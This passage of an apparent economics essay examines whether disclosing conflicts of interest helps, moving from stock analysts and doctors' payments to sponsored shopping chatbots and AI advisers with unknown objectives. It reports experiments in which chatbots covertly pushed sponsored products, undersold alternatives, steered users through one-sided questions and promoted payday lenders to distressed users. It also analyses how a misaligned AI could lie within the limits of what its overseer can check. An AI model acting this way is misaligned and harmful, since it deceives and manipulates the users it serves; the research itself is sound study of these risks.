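More reassuringly, Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that prices and trading volumes responded to upgrades and downgrades as if the market recognised analysts' conflicts, even during the late-1990s bubble. Some of this could be true even if small investors are naive, since large investors' trades can keep the price about right while individuals buy the wrong shares. But Agrawal and Chen also found that a stock's performance in the year after a revised recommendation was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict.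 That is hard to reconcile with the gap between 17.8% and 4.5%, though those figures come from following every rating literally, whereas Agrawal and Chen studied changes in ratings.

### Deliberate distortion or honest optimism

Analysts could also give inflated ratings without meaning to mislead. They have some choice over which companies to cover and may choose the ones they like. A bank may also underwrite a company because the bank's analyst sincerely admires it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) noted in an early version of their next paper that fines and a separation of research from banking are likely to work only if misaligned incentives cause the inflated ratings.

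Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, test whether analysts' optimism is sincere by comparing the rating and the earnings forecast that the same analyst usually publishes for a company. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, while an analyst who distorts on purpose has reason to inflate only the rating. Small investors followed ratings, but they bought after forecast changes in either direction. Large investors followed the direction of forecasts, and they are harder to fool. Managers also like a high rating, but they prefer a slightly low forecast just before they announce earnings, so that the company can beat it.

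Among companies that had recently issued shares, affiliated analysts gave higher ratings than unaffiliated ones, but their earnings forecasts were 7 cents per share lower on average. The researchers then compared the forecasts each analyst made in the 80 days before an annual earnings announcement with that analyst's outstanding rating. Affiliated analysts with the most optimistic ratings, relative to other analysts, made the most pessimistic forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts showed a slight opposite tendency that was not statistically significant.

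The timing of rating changes supports the same conclusion. Affiliated analysts waited 68 days longer than unaffiliated ones before downgrading a stock but only 8 days longer before upgrading one. But they revised their forecasts almost exactly as often as unaffiliated analysts. If they had been slow to accept bad news, their forecasts should have lagged too.

This is good evidence that many affiliated analysts knowingly distorted their advice. The others may also have done so, because an analyst can exaggerate a view he sincerely holds, and his rating and forecast would then still move together. By the researchers' two measures for individual analysts, between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts also distorted their advice strategically. An investor who knew only about underwriting ties could not have identified them.

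Here the analyst had two audiences and a different message for each, whereas in the cheap-talk models he has a single audience that draws the right conclusions from what he says. Large investors had little need of disclosure because they already discounted the ratings, while the small investors who needed it most were the least likely to use it.

### The rules of 2002 and the settlement of 2003

In May 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules written by the securities industry's two self-regulatory bodies at the time, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange. The rules applied to brokerages generally and required analysts to disclose conflicts of interest prominently in reports and public appearances. The best-known, NASD Rule 2711, also required each brokerage to publish the percentage of its ratings in each category,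 and the percentage of companies in each category that were its banking clients. From September 2002, every report also had to define its ratings. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2013), in *What Are Analysts Really Good At?*, collected the definitions of 173 brokerages and found that "buy" could mean that a stock would beat its industry, beat the market or earn some fixed return such as 10%, depending on the brokerage.

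The same rules also barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and barred brokerages from offering favourable research to win business or paying analysts for specific banking deals. Amendments in 2003 stopped analysts from joining sales pitches for banking work and banned retaliation against those who criticised a client. A separate SEC regulation that year required analysts to certify that their reports reflected their personal views.

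In April 2003, ten large firms settled with federal and state authorities, and two more followed in 2004 on much the same terms. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion, including penalties, repaid profits, and money for investor education and independent research. They had to physically separate their research and banking departments, restrict conversations between them, and stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue. For several years they also had to give customers research from independent firms.

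Most of this goes beyond mandatory disclosure as the models define it, which reveals a bias but does not change it. The separation rules were meant to reduce the bias.

### What happened to the ratings

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, whose results GAO summarises, found that brokerages had at one point issued 35 "buy" ratings for every "sell". By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. According to the magazine Institutional Investor, Morgan Stanley's share of "sell" ratings rose from zero to 22% in about a year, after the firm redesigned its rating system.

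Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Although the mix improved, ratings as a whole became less informative.

An example shows why the first two changes go together. Suppose half of all stocks are good and the rest are bad. An optimistic brokerage rates every good stock and half of the bad ones "buy". Its "buy" raises the probability that a stock is good from 50% to 67%, and its "hold" proves that the stock is bad. A stricter brokerage rates only half of the good stocks "buy" and none of the bad ones. Its "buy" proves that the stock is good, but its "hold" raises the probability that the stock is bad only from 50% to 67%. An investor learns the same amount on average from either brokerage, so a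 move from optimism to strictness cannot by itself explain the overall loss of information.

A likelier explanation is that many brokerages replaced their five rating categories with three. If "strong buy" and "buy" become one category, an investor can no longer tell an analyst's favourite stocks from the merely good ones. Analysts seem to have wanted the distinction back, because they have since used a "top pick" label extensively. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* finds that top picks are worth more to investors than ordinary "buy" ratings, even though the companies picked are more often banking clients. Institutions can tell the good top picks from the bad ones, but individual investors cannot, so the old difference between the two groups seems to have persisted after the reforms.

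The studies that GAO reviewed had mixed findings on the wider benefits. One of three studies found that recommendations became more profitable to follow. One of four found that the market reacted more strongly to ratings after the reforms, while the other three found that changes in ratings became less informative to investors or were no more informative than before. The findings of two studies on earnings forecasts were also mixed. One found that investment banks' forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, and the other found that the general upward bias in forecasts shrank.

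The evidence on bias itself is more favourable. Kadan and colleagues found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, though they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Other conflicts continued. Mola and Guidolin (2007), in *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, found that from 1995 to 2003 analysts were 32% more likely to issue favourable ratings of stocks held by their own firm's mutual funds. They note that the new rules may not have addressed this tie.

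### Why the effect of disclosure is hard to isolate

The same rules made firms disclose their banking relationships and separate their analysts from their investment bankers, so the effects of the two changes are hard to distinguish. An analyst who downgraded a banking client in 2003 may have done so because readers could now see the relationship, or because the bankers could no longer affect his pay.

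Other things changed too. The share of "buy" ratings began to fall in mid-2000, almost two years before the first rules, as the internet bubble collapsed and analysts had more bad news to report. In October 2000, Regulation FD stopped companies from giving analysts important information before releasing it to the public. Chen and Palmon note in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD* that this curtailed analysts' private access to managers. The investigations also embarrassed the large banks and warned small investors more forcefully than a footnote in a report could.

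The rules covered all brokerages, but the settlement at first covered only ten. Madureira (2004) used this difference in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* to compare the settling firms with the ten next-largest brokerages. Both groups became less optimistic, but the settling firms issued negative ratings much more often, which suggests that the settlement had an effect beyond that of the general rules. The comparison does not show how much disclosure contributed, because the general rules contained both disclosure and separation. The settling firms had also suffered the worst publicity and had the most reason to look strict.

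There is better evidence that the published figures were useful to anyone who read them. As the example of the two brokerages suggests, a "buy" should mean more from a firm that seldom says it. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* reports this pattern in research by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues on 438,000 recommendations. Among downgrades, however, those from optimistic brokerages outperformed those from pessimistic ones by 0.46 percentage points a month. *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013), which covers 50 large brokerages between 2003 and 2011, reports that upgrades to "buy" were less profitable where more of the companies with that rating were banking clients.

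Disclosure may also have changed banks' ratings even if investors did not read it. A bank that has to print that 90% of its ratings are "buy" may prefer to issue fewer of them, much as some advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment gave up a conflict of interest when others would see it. But any such effect did not keep growing. In the same study of 50 brokerages, the share of "buy" ratings rose again between 2003 and 2011, although the percentage of "buy"-rated companies that were banking clients fell.

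### The rules in 2026

The general rules still apply, but the settlement's special restrictions have ended. FINRA, which took over the industry's self-regulation in 2007, replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. In 2025 the banks asked to be released from what remained of the settlement, arguing that the restrictions were no longer necessary (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025). The SEC consented on December 5 and announced its decision in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A federal court granted the request in the Merrill Lynch case on December 16, according to NYU Law's record of the case.

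Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, criticised the decision, partly because the settlement had required a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers and Rule 2241 does not. In *Time to Move On*, published in January 2026, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that the rule still requires barriers between the two sides and prominent disclosure of conflicts. It also keeps bankers away from draft reports and analysts' pay, and it covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. Cook adds that when several banks competed for a share offering in 2014, analysts at firms inside and outside the settlement broke the rules against soliciting business. His point about that episode is fair, but it cannot show how many others the chaperones prevented.

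The rules may loosen further. FINRA's agenda of October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" its research rules as far as the law allows. FINRA held a roundtable in January and was still gathering views, but had not published a proposal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits how much FINRA can loosen the rules, because the Act requires rules on analysts' conflicts.

The end of the settlement could make a cleaner experiment than its beginning, because a few large banks lose their extra restrictions while disclosure stays the same at every firm. If analysts at those banks then become more favourable to banking clients than analysts elsewhere, that would be evidence that disclosure and the general separation rules were not enough on their own.

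### Payments to doctors

Drug companies pay many doctors for speeches, consulting, travel and meals. A patient whose doctor prescribes an expensive branded drug may wonder whether a cheaper one would do as well. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires makers of drugs, medical devices and medical supplies to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government has published these payments in a searchable database, Open Payments, since 2014. Congress later extended the law to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other professions.

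The law does not limit the payments or require the doctor to mention them, so a patient has to look them up. This avoids the pressure that Sah, Loewenstein and Cain observed when an adviser disclosed a conflict in person, but it also means that many patients never learn of the conflict. A payment is also not the same as a bias, because a company may pay a doctor who already preferred its drug.

Some states had disclosure laws before the federal one, which allows some comparisons. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) studied laws in Maine and West Virginia and found that they had little or no effect on whether doctors switched patients from branded to generic cholesterol drugs and antidepressants. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, studied a 2009 Massachusetts law by comparing doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border in states without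 such a law. They found that prescriptions fell in all three classes of drugs they examined: cholesterol drugs, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

Comparing doctors across the border removes many differences between them, but it has the same weakness as the evidence on analysts. Massachusetts restricted gifts and meals at the same time as it required disclosure, so doctors may have prescribed differently because they received less. The federal law comes closer to requiring disclosure alone, and it appears to have had little effect on payments. In a later paper, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda estimated that publication reduced monthly payments by about 2% on average, so few doctors seem to have refused the money because of the database.

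Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed American adults before and after the federal data became widely available, using states with earlier disclosure laws as a comparison. Patients did not become significantly more likely to know whether their own doctor had received payments. Yet their trust in doctors declined, even among those whose own doctors had taken no money. For these patients, the database seems to have worked more like a general warning that doctors may be biased than like mandatory disclosure. They had a reason to doubt their doctor but did not know whether the doubt was justified, so an honest doctor would find it harder to persuade a patient who really needs the expensive drug.

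## A shopping chatbot whose sponsors the user cannot see

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend headphones usually cannot look up who sponsors it, whereas a patient can look up who has paid her doctor. The chatbot may also favour a different brand each time the user asks for something new. Her position is like that of a patient whose doctor may lean either way, because she should discount whatever the chatbot is paid to promote but does not know which product that is.

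Suppose a chatbot recommends one of five books to a shopper, and each book is equally likely to suit her best. Half of all chatbots are honest and name the best book. The other half name whichever book a publisher has paid for, which is equally likely to be any of the five. If she cannot see the sponsor, the recommended book is the best one 60% of the time and each of the other four is best 10% of the time, so she should follow the advice.

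Now suppose a label shows her which book is sponsored. If the chatbot recommends a book without the label, she can be sure it is the best. A labelled recommendation is right only a third of the time. It is still her best guess, but she knows to look further. If she could find the best book by herself half of the time, searching whenever the recommendation is labelled would raise her chance of getting it from 60% to 70%.

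As with the analyst who promotes every stock, disclosure can only help her here, but the benefit depends on her using the label.

### An experiment with e-book readers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers' software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality.

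One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without saying they were sponsored. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot retrieved five books for each request, one of them sponsored.

In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but left the catalogue descriptions unchanged. In the persuasion group, it had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit doing so. In the label group, it pushed just as hard, but participants saw a warning that it would promote some books, and those books had the word "Sponsored" next to them. In the concealment group, it had instructions to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

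Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them make that choice again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book at first | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
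| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

A user choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the share of users who chose one, compared with search. The five models did not differ significantly.

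The chatbot persuaded people partly by neglecting the alternatives. In the persuasion group, it wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it was much more likely to add caveats to the unsponsored books. Caveats and flat descriptions of the unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot praised sponsored books so consistently that the effect of praise is hard to measure. But it suggests that labels have a weakness, because a reader who sees a label on the sponsored book still can't tell from it that the chatbot has undersold the other four.

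### Why the labels made so little difference

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1, so a worthwhile reduction remains possible. The comparison is less reliable because the two groups took part in separate studies, the persuasion group in January and the label group in February. The label group also received a warning, so we cannot separate its effect from that of the labels.

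The evidence is much clearer that labels left most of the persuasion intact. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot's praise for a book was not evidence that the book was the best choice. Participants who fully accounted for this would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, 41 percentage points less often than the persuasion group. Even the largest reduction in the confidence interval for the labels' effect is less than a third of that. The benchmark is rough, because a longer description may also have given participants real reasons to like a book.

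Only 40% of the label group said they had noticed any bias, although all had received the warning. Some may have said no because they did not think of openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with what the chatbot told them.

Disclosure failed here because people discounted the advice too little, like the estimators in the coin-jar experiment. In the cheap-talk models, disclosure does harm by making the sender vaguer. The chatbot did not become vaguer. It had the same instructions to persuade in both groups and used almost the same techniques.

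We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how a company would respond if shoppers did learn to distrust labelled recommendations. The company might rewrite the chatbot's instructions, and the problem in the models could then appear as well.

Labels could also backfire by changing the company's tactics. Concealed persuasion led 40.7% of participants to a sponsored book, significantly fewer than the 55.5% with open persuasion and labels. This comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups within the February study. A chatbot cannot push products as hard when it has to avoid suspicion. If a labelling rule led a company to switch from covert to open promotion, more shoppers might end up with sponsored products, though more of them would also know that they had been steered.

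### Whether the persuasion did any harm

Participants in the persuasion groups were about as likely to keep their book as those in the other groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced the participants it persuaded. But the similar rates are weak evidence that the persuasion was harmless. The sponsored book was one of five that matched the participant's request, so choosing it may have done little harm. Most participants also preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that few wanted any of the books very much. Bad advice about a mortgage or a medical treatment could do far more harm.

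After the debriefing, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, with or without labels, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. If people had already learned what they needed to know from the labels, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds. But the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some people may have been reacting to that.

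### Asking questions that allow for bias

Shoppers can also try to correct for a bias by changing what they ask. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) models this as a game in which the user is the sender. She knows what she wants, and the website decides how to respond to her query. When the researchers searched a shopping site for a headset, the top results were headphones costing $25 to $40. When they set a maximum price of $19, the second result still cost $21, but the rest of the first page was below the limit.

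A website that expects shoppers to understate their budgets can give their price limits less weight, and shoppers then have to set them even lower. This is the same cycle of exaggeration and discounting as in the Crawford–Sobel model. Queries can also lose all influence. In one example, a site earns an extra commission if it ranks the more expensive of two pairs of headphones first, but suffers a loss if the shopper is dissatisfied. The site follows her query if the commission is smaller than the loss, but if the commission is larger, it puts the expensive pair first whatever she asks for.

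Aryal and colleagues assume that the user knows the website's incentives. That is reasonable for prices, because a site that takes a percentage of each sale earns more from expensive products. But a shopper who does not know which brand is paying the site cannot tell which way to adjust her query. Disclosing the sponsor would tell her, although the site could then expect her to make that adjustment.

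A user may be able to protect herself without knowing the sponsor by asking for facts before a recommendation. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download. These models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1%.

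A table probably works well for flights because price is the most important difference. It might help less with books, where what matters is harder to put into a column, and it would not help a user who does not think to ask for one. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the ten models did so in 96% of trials with a user who described financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, did so in all 200 trials.

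A sponsor can also influence the questions the chatbot asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. One model asked the shopper a question about her preferences. A separate program, which had no information about which product was sponsored, then recommended one.

Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the other pair is better on the feature the shopper cares about most, and both have the same battery life. If the chatbot asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more to her, she truthfully says comfort. The program that makes the recommendation then picks the sponsored pair, although the other would suit her better. In a study of 40 test cases, instructing the chatbot to ask such one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%.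 Telling the model only that the platform would benefit from one product had no effect. The study shows that this steering is possible, but not that shopping chatbots do it. Labeling the headphones as sponsored would not reveal the steering, and neither would inspecting the recommendation program.

### How ChatGPT labels its ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to some American users in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label the ads as sponsored, keep them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence the answers. The ads appear on the free and cheapest paid plans, but not near topics such as health or politics. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries by October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

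This policy goes further than disclosure because it aims to keep the answer unbiased and confine the sponsor's influence to the ad. The closest match in the e-book experiment is the placement group, where the chatbot showed sponsored books first but did not argue for them, and those books gained little. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its labels only have to identify ads, which is easier than helping users discount a persuasive recommendation.

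But users cannot easily check that promise. A company's statement that its answers are unbiased is itself cheap talk unless an outsider can verify it. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but satisfied users may still be getting biased advice. In the e-book experiment, people rated their experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuasive chatbot and the placement one.

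Ad formats have since become more varied. In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click on an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. A user who understands this knows whose interests the agent serves, so the bias is no longer private. But the label group's choices suggest she might still be too easily persuaded. In October, OpenAI also began testing ads that appear while users wait for a response (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

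Other companies could sell influence over the answer itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies parts of a model's internal network that make it more likely to recommend a particular brand, and proposes that the platform charge advertisers for strengthening the effect of those parts. The proposed pricing accounts for harm to users as well as the platform's revenue. But there would be no separate ad to label, and a user warned that the answer was sponsored would still have to work out how it had changed.

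Salvi and colleagues argue that labels are not enough and suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, restricting some persuasive techniques and having independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions and behaviour. Auditors could have found the bias in their experiment by reading the instructions, but they would have to test the chatbot's behaviour to find a bias that came from its training or from changes to its internal network.

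## An AI adviser whose objective is unknown

An AI system can acquire an aim during training that nobody specified. Its developer may then know as little about its bias as its users do, in which case a rule requiring the developer to disclose the bias achieves nothing until somebody discovers it. How much that discovery would help users depends on whether the AI changes its advice once they know about the bias.

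### How language models behave when given a bias

*Truthful AI Advisors*, a benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, has eight language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel model. Four are older, such as GPT-4o, and four are newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5.5. In each of 39,569 calls, a model was given the state, its bias and both parties' payoffs, then sent the receiver one message. The researchers tested a bias of zero and four upward biases, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

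A strategic sender with a bias of 0.12 would say only whether the state was above or below 0.26. The models instead reported a number, usually the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.50, that sum would be 0.62. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the sum, and with no bias the models reported the state.

The table shows how much information the messages contained, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

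| Bias | Best equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required message format in 16% of its calls. The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always contained far more information than any equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of telling them to be honest made almost no difference.

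None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without a hint, but some could play it when the researchers told them how many intervals it had. With that hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so less often, and the four older models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula from their training data instead of deriving it.

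The models also had little reason to be vague. The receiver in the benchmark is a statistical procedure that learns from the record what each message means, so it can undo a constant exaggeration. A sender with a bias of 0.12 who adds it to every report then loses 0.0144, because the receiver learns the true state and chooses an action 0.12 below the sender's ideal. The same sender would lose 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

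### What disclosure does if the AI simply adds its bias

Suppose an AI has a bias of 0.12 and always reports the state plus the bias, or 1 if the sum is above 1. A user who knows the bias can subtract it from the report. She makes a mistake only when the report is 1, and her average loss is about 0.0001.

Now suppose she knows the size of the bias but thinks it equally likely to point up or down. If the AI reports 0.62, the state is either 0.50 or 0.74, and her best choice is 0.62. She is then wrong by 0.12, so her squared loss is b², or 0.0144. Extreme reports reveal the direction, since an AI that leans downward could never report 0.95, which lowers her average loss to 0.011.

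The table compares this AI with an expert who plays the best equilibrium in each case.

| Adviser with a bias of 0.12 | Receiver's loss, direction disclosed | Receiver's loss, direction private |
|---|---|---|
| AI that always adds its bias | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| Strategic expert | 0.035 | 0.012 |

When the direction of the bias is private, the two advisers are almost equally useful, because each recommends the state plus its bias. When the direction is disclosed, the strategic expert expects the receiver to correct his advice and sends only one of two vague messages, while the AI's recommendations stay the same and she can correct them. Disclosure therefore nearly eliminates her loss with the AI but almost triples it with the expert.

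The same holds if she knows the direction of the AI's bias but not its size. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2 upward, she subtracts 0.15 and is wrong by 0.05, a loss of 0.0025. In general, her loss is roughly the variance of the bias, and disclosing the bias removes that loss. If the adviser were a strategic expert, disclosing which of the same two biases it had would leave her slightly worse off.

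The receiver may not need a disclosure rule. If the AI reports 0.62 and she later learns that the state was 0.50, she knows that it adds 0.12. A single checked report is therefore enough to reveal its bias, while a human analyst's record takes much longer to interpret.

All of this assumes that the AI does not react to what the user knows. The benchmark did not test this assumption, because its prompts never varied whether the receiver knew the bias, and every bias was upward. A model that learned that users subtract 0.12 might start adding 0.24, just as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosure. The models also answered each question separately and never saw how the receiver responded, whereas a company that trains its adviser on users' choices gives it that feedback.

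### An AI that learns from how people respond

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that starts with no strategy and learns one by trial and error. The adviser is a simple learning algorithm that sees one of a fixed number of evenly spaced states between 0 and 1 and sends a message. It keeps a running estimate of how well each message has worked in each state and usually sends the one that has worked best, but occasionally tries another at random. The receiver always knows how the algorithm currently uses its messages and responds to each message with the average state in which the algorithm sends it.

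If the algorithm has a bias larger than half the gap between neighbouring states, it provably never settles on any equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it kept changing its language indefinitely. It used one or a few fixed messages for the highest states. For lower states, its messages nearly revealed the state, but their meanings kept shifting.

To see why, take a bias of 0.1 and suppose that each message currently identifies one state. In state 0.3 the algorithm's reward is highest when the action is 0.4, so it learns to send the message that means 0.4. Because this message is now also sent in lower states, the receiver learns to respond with a lower action, and the algorithm moves up again. Eventually the algorithm stops using the lowest message except in random trials. These trials can happen in any state, so the receiver responds to that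 message with an action near 0.5. This is close to the best action for the algorithm in states slightly below the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

On average, both the AI and the receiver did better in these simulations than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. As in the benchmark, the AI revealed more than a fully strategic sender would, even though here it was responding to its own payoffs. A company whose interests differ from its users' might therefore prefer a learning algorithm to a carefully designed strategy.

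The receiver in this model knows much more than a disclosure rule would tell her. If she knew only that the algorithm had a bias of 0.1, she could not correct for it by subtracting 0.1, because the exaggeration differs between messages and keeps changing. She would need a record of what each message has recently meant. Calvano and colleagues found that their results also hold if she has to learn this, provided she learns faster than the algorithm. If she learned more slowly, they expect the advice would be less informative and possibly babbling. They did not study a receiver who is unsure of the bias, so their results do not show whether hiding it would do better still.

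Exaggeration does not prove that an algorithm is biased, either. In their simulations with 21 states and no bias, the algorithm achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit of communication but never quite reached full revelation. The receiver knows that any message might be a random trial, so she chooses an action slightly closer to the middle than the message suggests. The algorithm can then gain by exaggerating in both directions, and it eventually uses the same message for several states near each end of the scale. A user who saw only its reports of high states might mistake the exaggeration for an upward bias.

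The developer faces a similar problem if he does not know whether the algorithm's aims match those of its users, because no single pace for phasing out the random trials is best in both cases. Phasing them out very slowly nearly always led to full revelation when the algorithm had no bias, but phasing them out too slowly reduced the algorithm's own payoff when it had one.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

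A user who does not know what an AI wants can also limit how much of her decision depends on it. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer must decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each treated patient who needed it, loses 1 for each who did not, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The payoffs below are averages per patient.

The designer knows from past data what share of a group needs the treatment. She can give the AI one more attribute of each patient, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats, but she does not know whether it predicts who needs treatment. The AI has that information and reports how often patients with and without the attribute need treatment. She then treats everyone whose reported chance of needing it is at least 50%. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one's objective is to do as much harm as possible.

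The misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to fit what the designer already knows. Suppose she knows that 25% of the group need treatment and 25% have the attribute. The AI can claim that everyone with the attribute needs treatment and nobody else does, because the overall rate is then still 25%. It cannot persuade her to treat the 75% without the attribute, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be at least 37.5% of the whole group, which is more than the 25% she knows need it.

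In the best case, the AI is aligned and the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. She treats all of them and gains 0.25. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and none of the patients with the attribute need treatment. It claims that they all do, so she treats them and loses 0.25. If she gives the AI no attribute, she treats nobody and gets 0.

Fudenberg and Liang call the first option the trust point and the second the distrust point. If α is the probability that the AI is misaligned and she weighs the two extreme cases by these odds, trust gives her

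0.25(1 − α) − 0.25α = 0.25(1 − 2α).

Trust is therefore better if the AI is more likely to be aligned than misaligned. At α = 0.2 she expects to gain 0.15.

She can also choose a rarer attribute. If only 10% of patients have it, she can gain or lose at most 0.10, because the AI cannot get anyone else treated. At α = 0.2 this gives her only 0.06, so she would choose it only if she could not accept a worst-case loss of 0.25.

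### Groups in which the AI has more room to lie

The choice is harder when between a third and two thirds of a group need treatment. Suppose 40% do, and the designer gives the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have. At best, she gains 0.40. In the worst case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, but the AI claims that none of them do and that two thirds of the others do. The claimed overall rate is still 40%, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the other 60%, none of whom need it, and loses 0.60.

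An attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have would prevent this. To get the remaining patients treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them needed treatment, which would be more than 40% of the group. At most, it could misdirect treatment to the patients with the attribute. Fudenberg and Liang call this compromise the hedge point.

| Share needing treatment | Choice | Share with the attribute | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
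|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Trust | 25% | +0.25 | −0.25 | Below 50% |
| 25% | Distrust | No attribute | 0 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 40% | Trust | 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 | Below 33% |
| 40% | Hedge | Just under 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 | 33% to 50% |
| 40% | Distrust | No attribute | 0 | 0 | Above 50% |

A designer with several such groups should start hedging in some before others as the chance of misalignment rises. In a group where 65% need treatment, hedging becomes worthwhile when that chance passes about 13%. In a group where 52% need treatment, she should wait until it reaches about 48%, because hedging in such an evenly divided group leaves the AI almost no influence.

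She can do better if she also knows something about how predictive an attribute can be. Suppose again that 25% of the group need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, so that trusting and distrusting it both give her 0 on average. Fudenberg and Liang's solution is an attribute that about 13% of patients have, chosen so that at least 13% of the patients with it and at least 13% of those without it need treatment. In the best case, everyone with the attribute needs treatment and she gains 0.13. In the worst case, most of the patients she treats do not need it, but some do, and she loses 0.10. On average, she gains slightly. With attributes of this kind, the AI can show that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient does not.

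### If the AI is biased but not hostile

The largest assumption is that a misaligned AI wants to do as much harm as possible. Most of the advisers in earlier sections wanted something more specific, such as a higher share price or more treatment. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly aligned advisers to future work.

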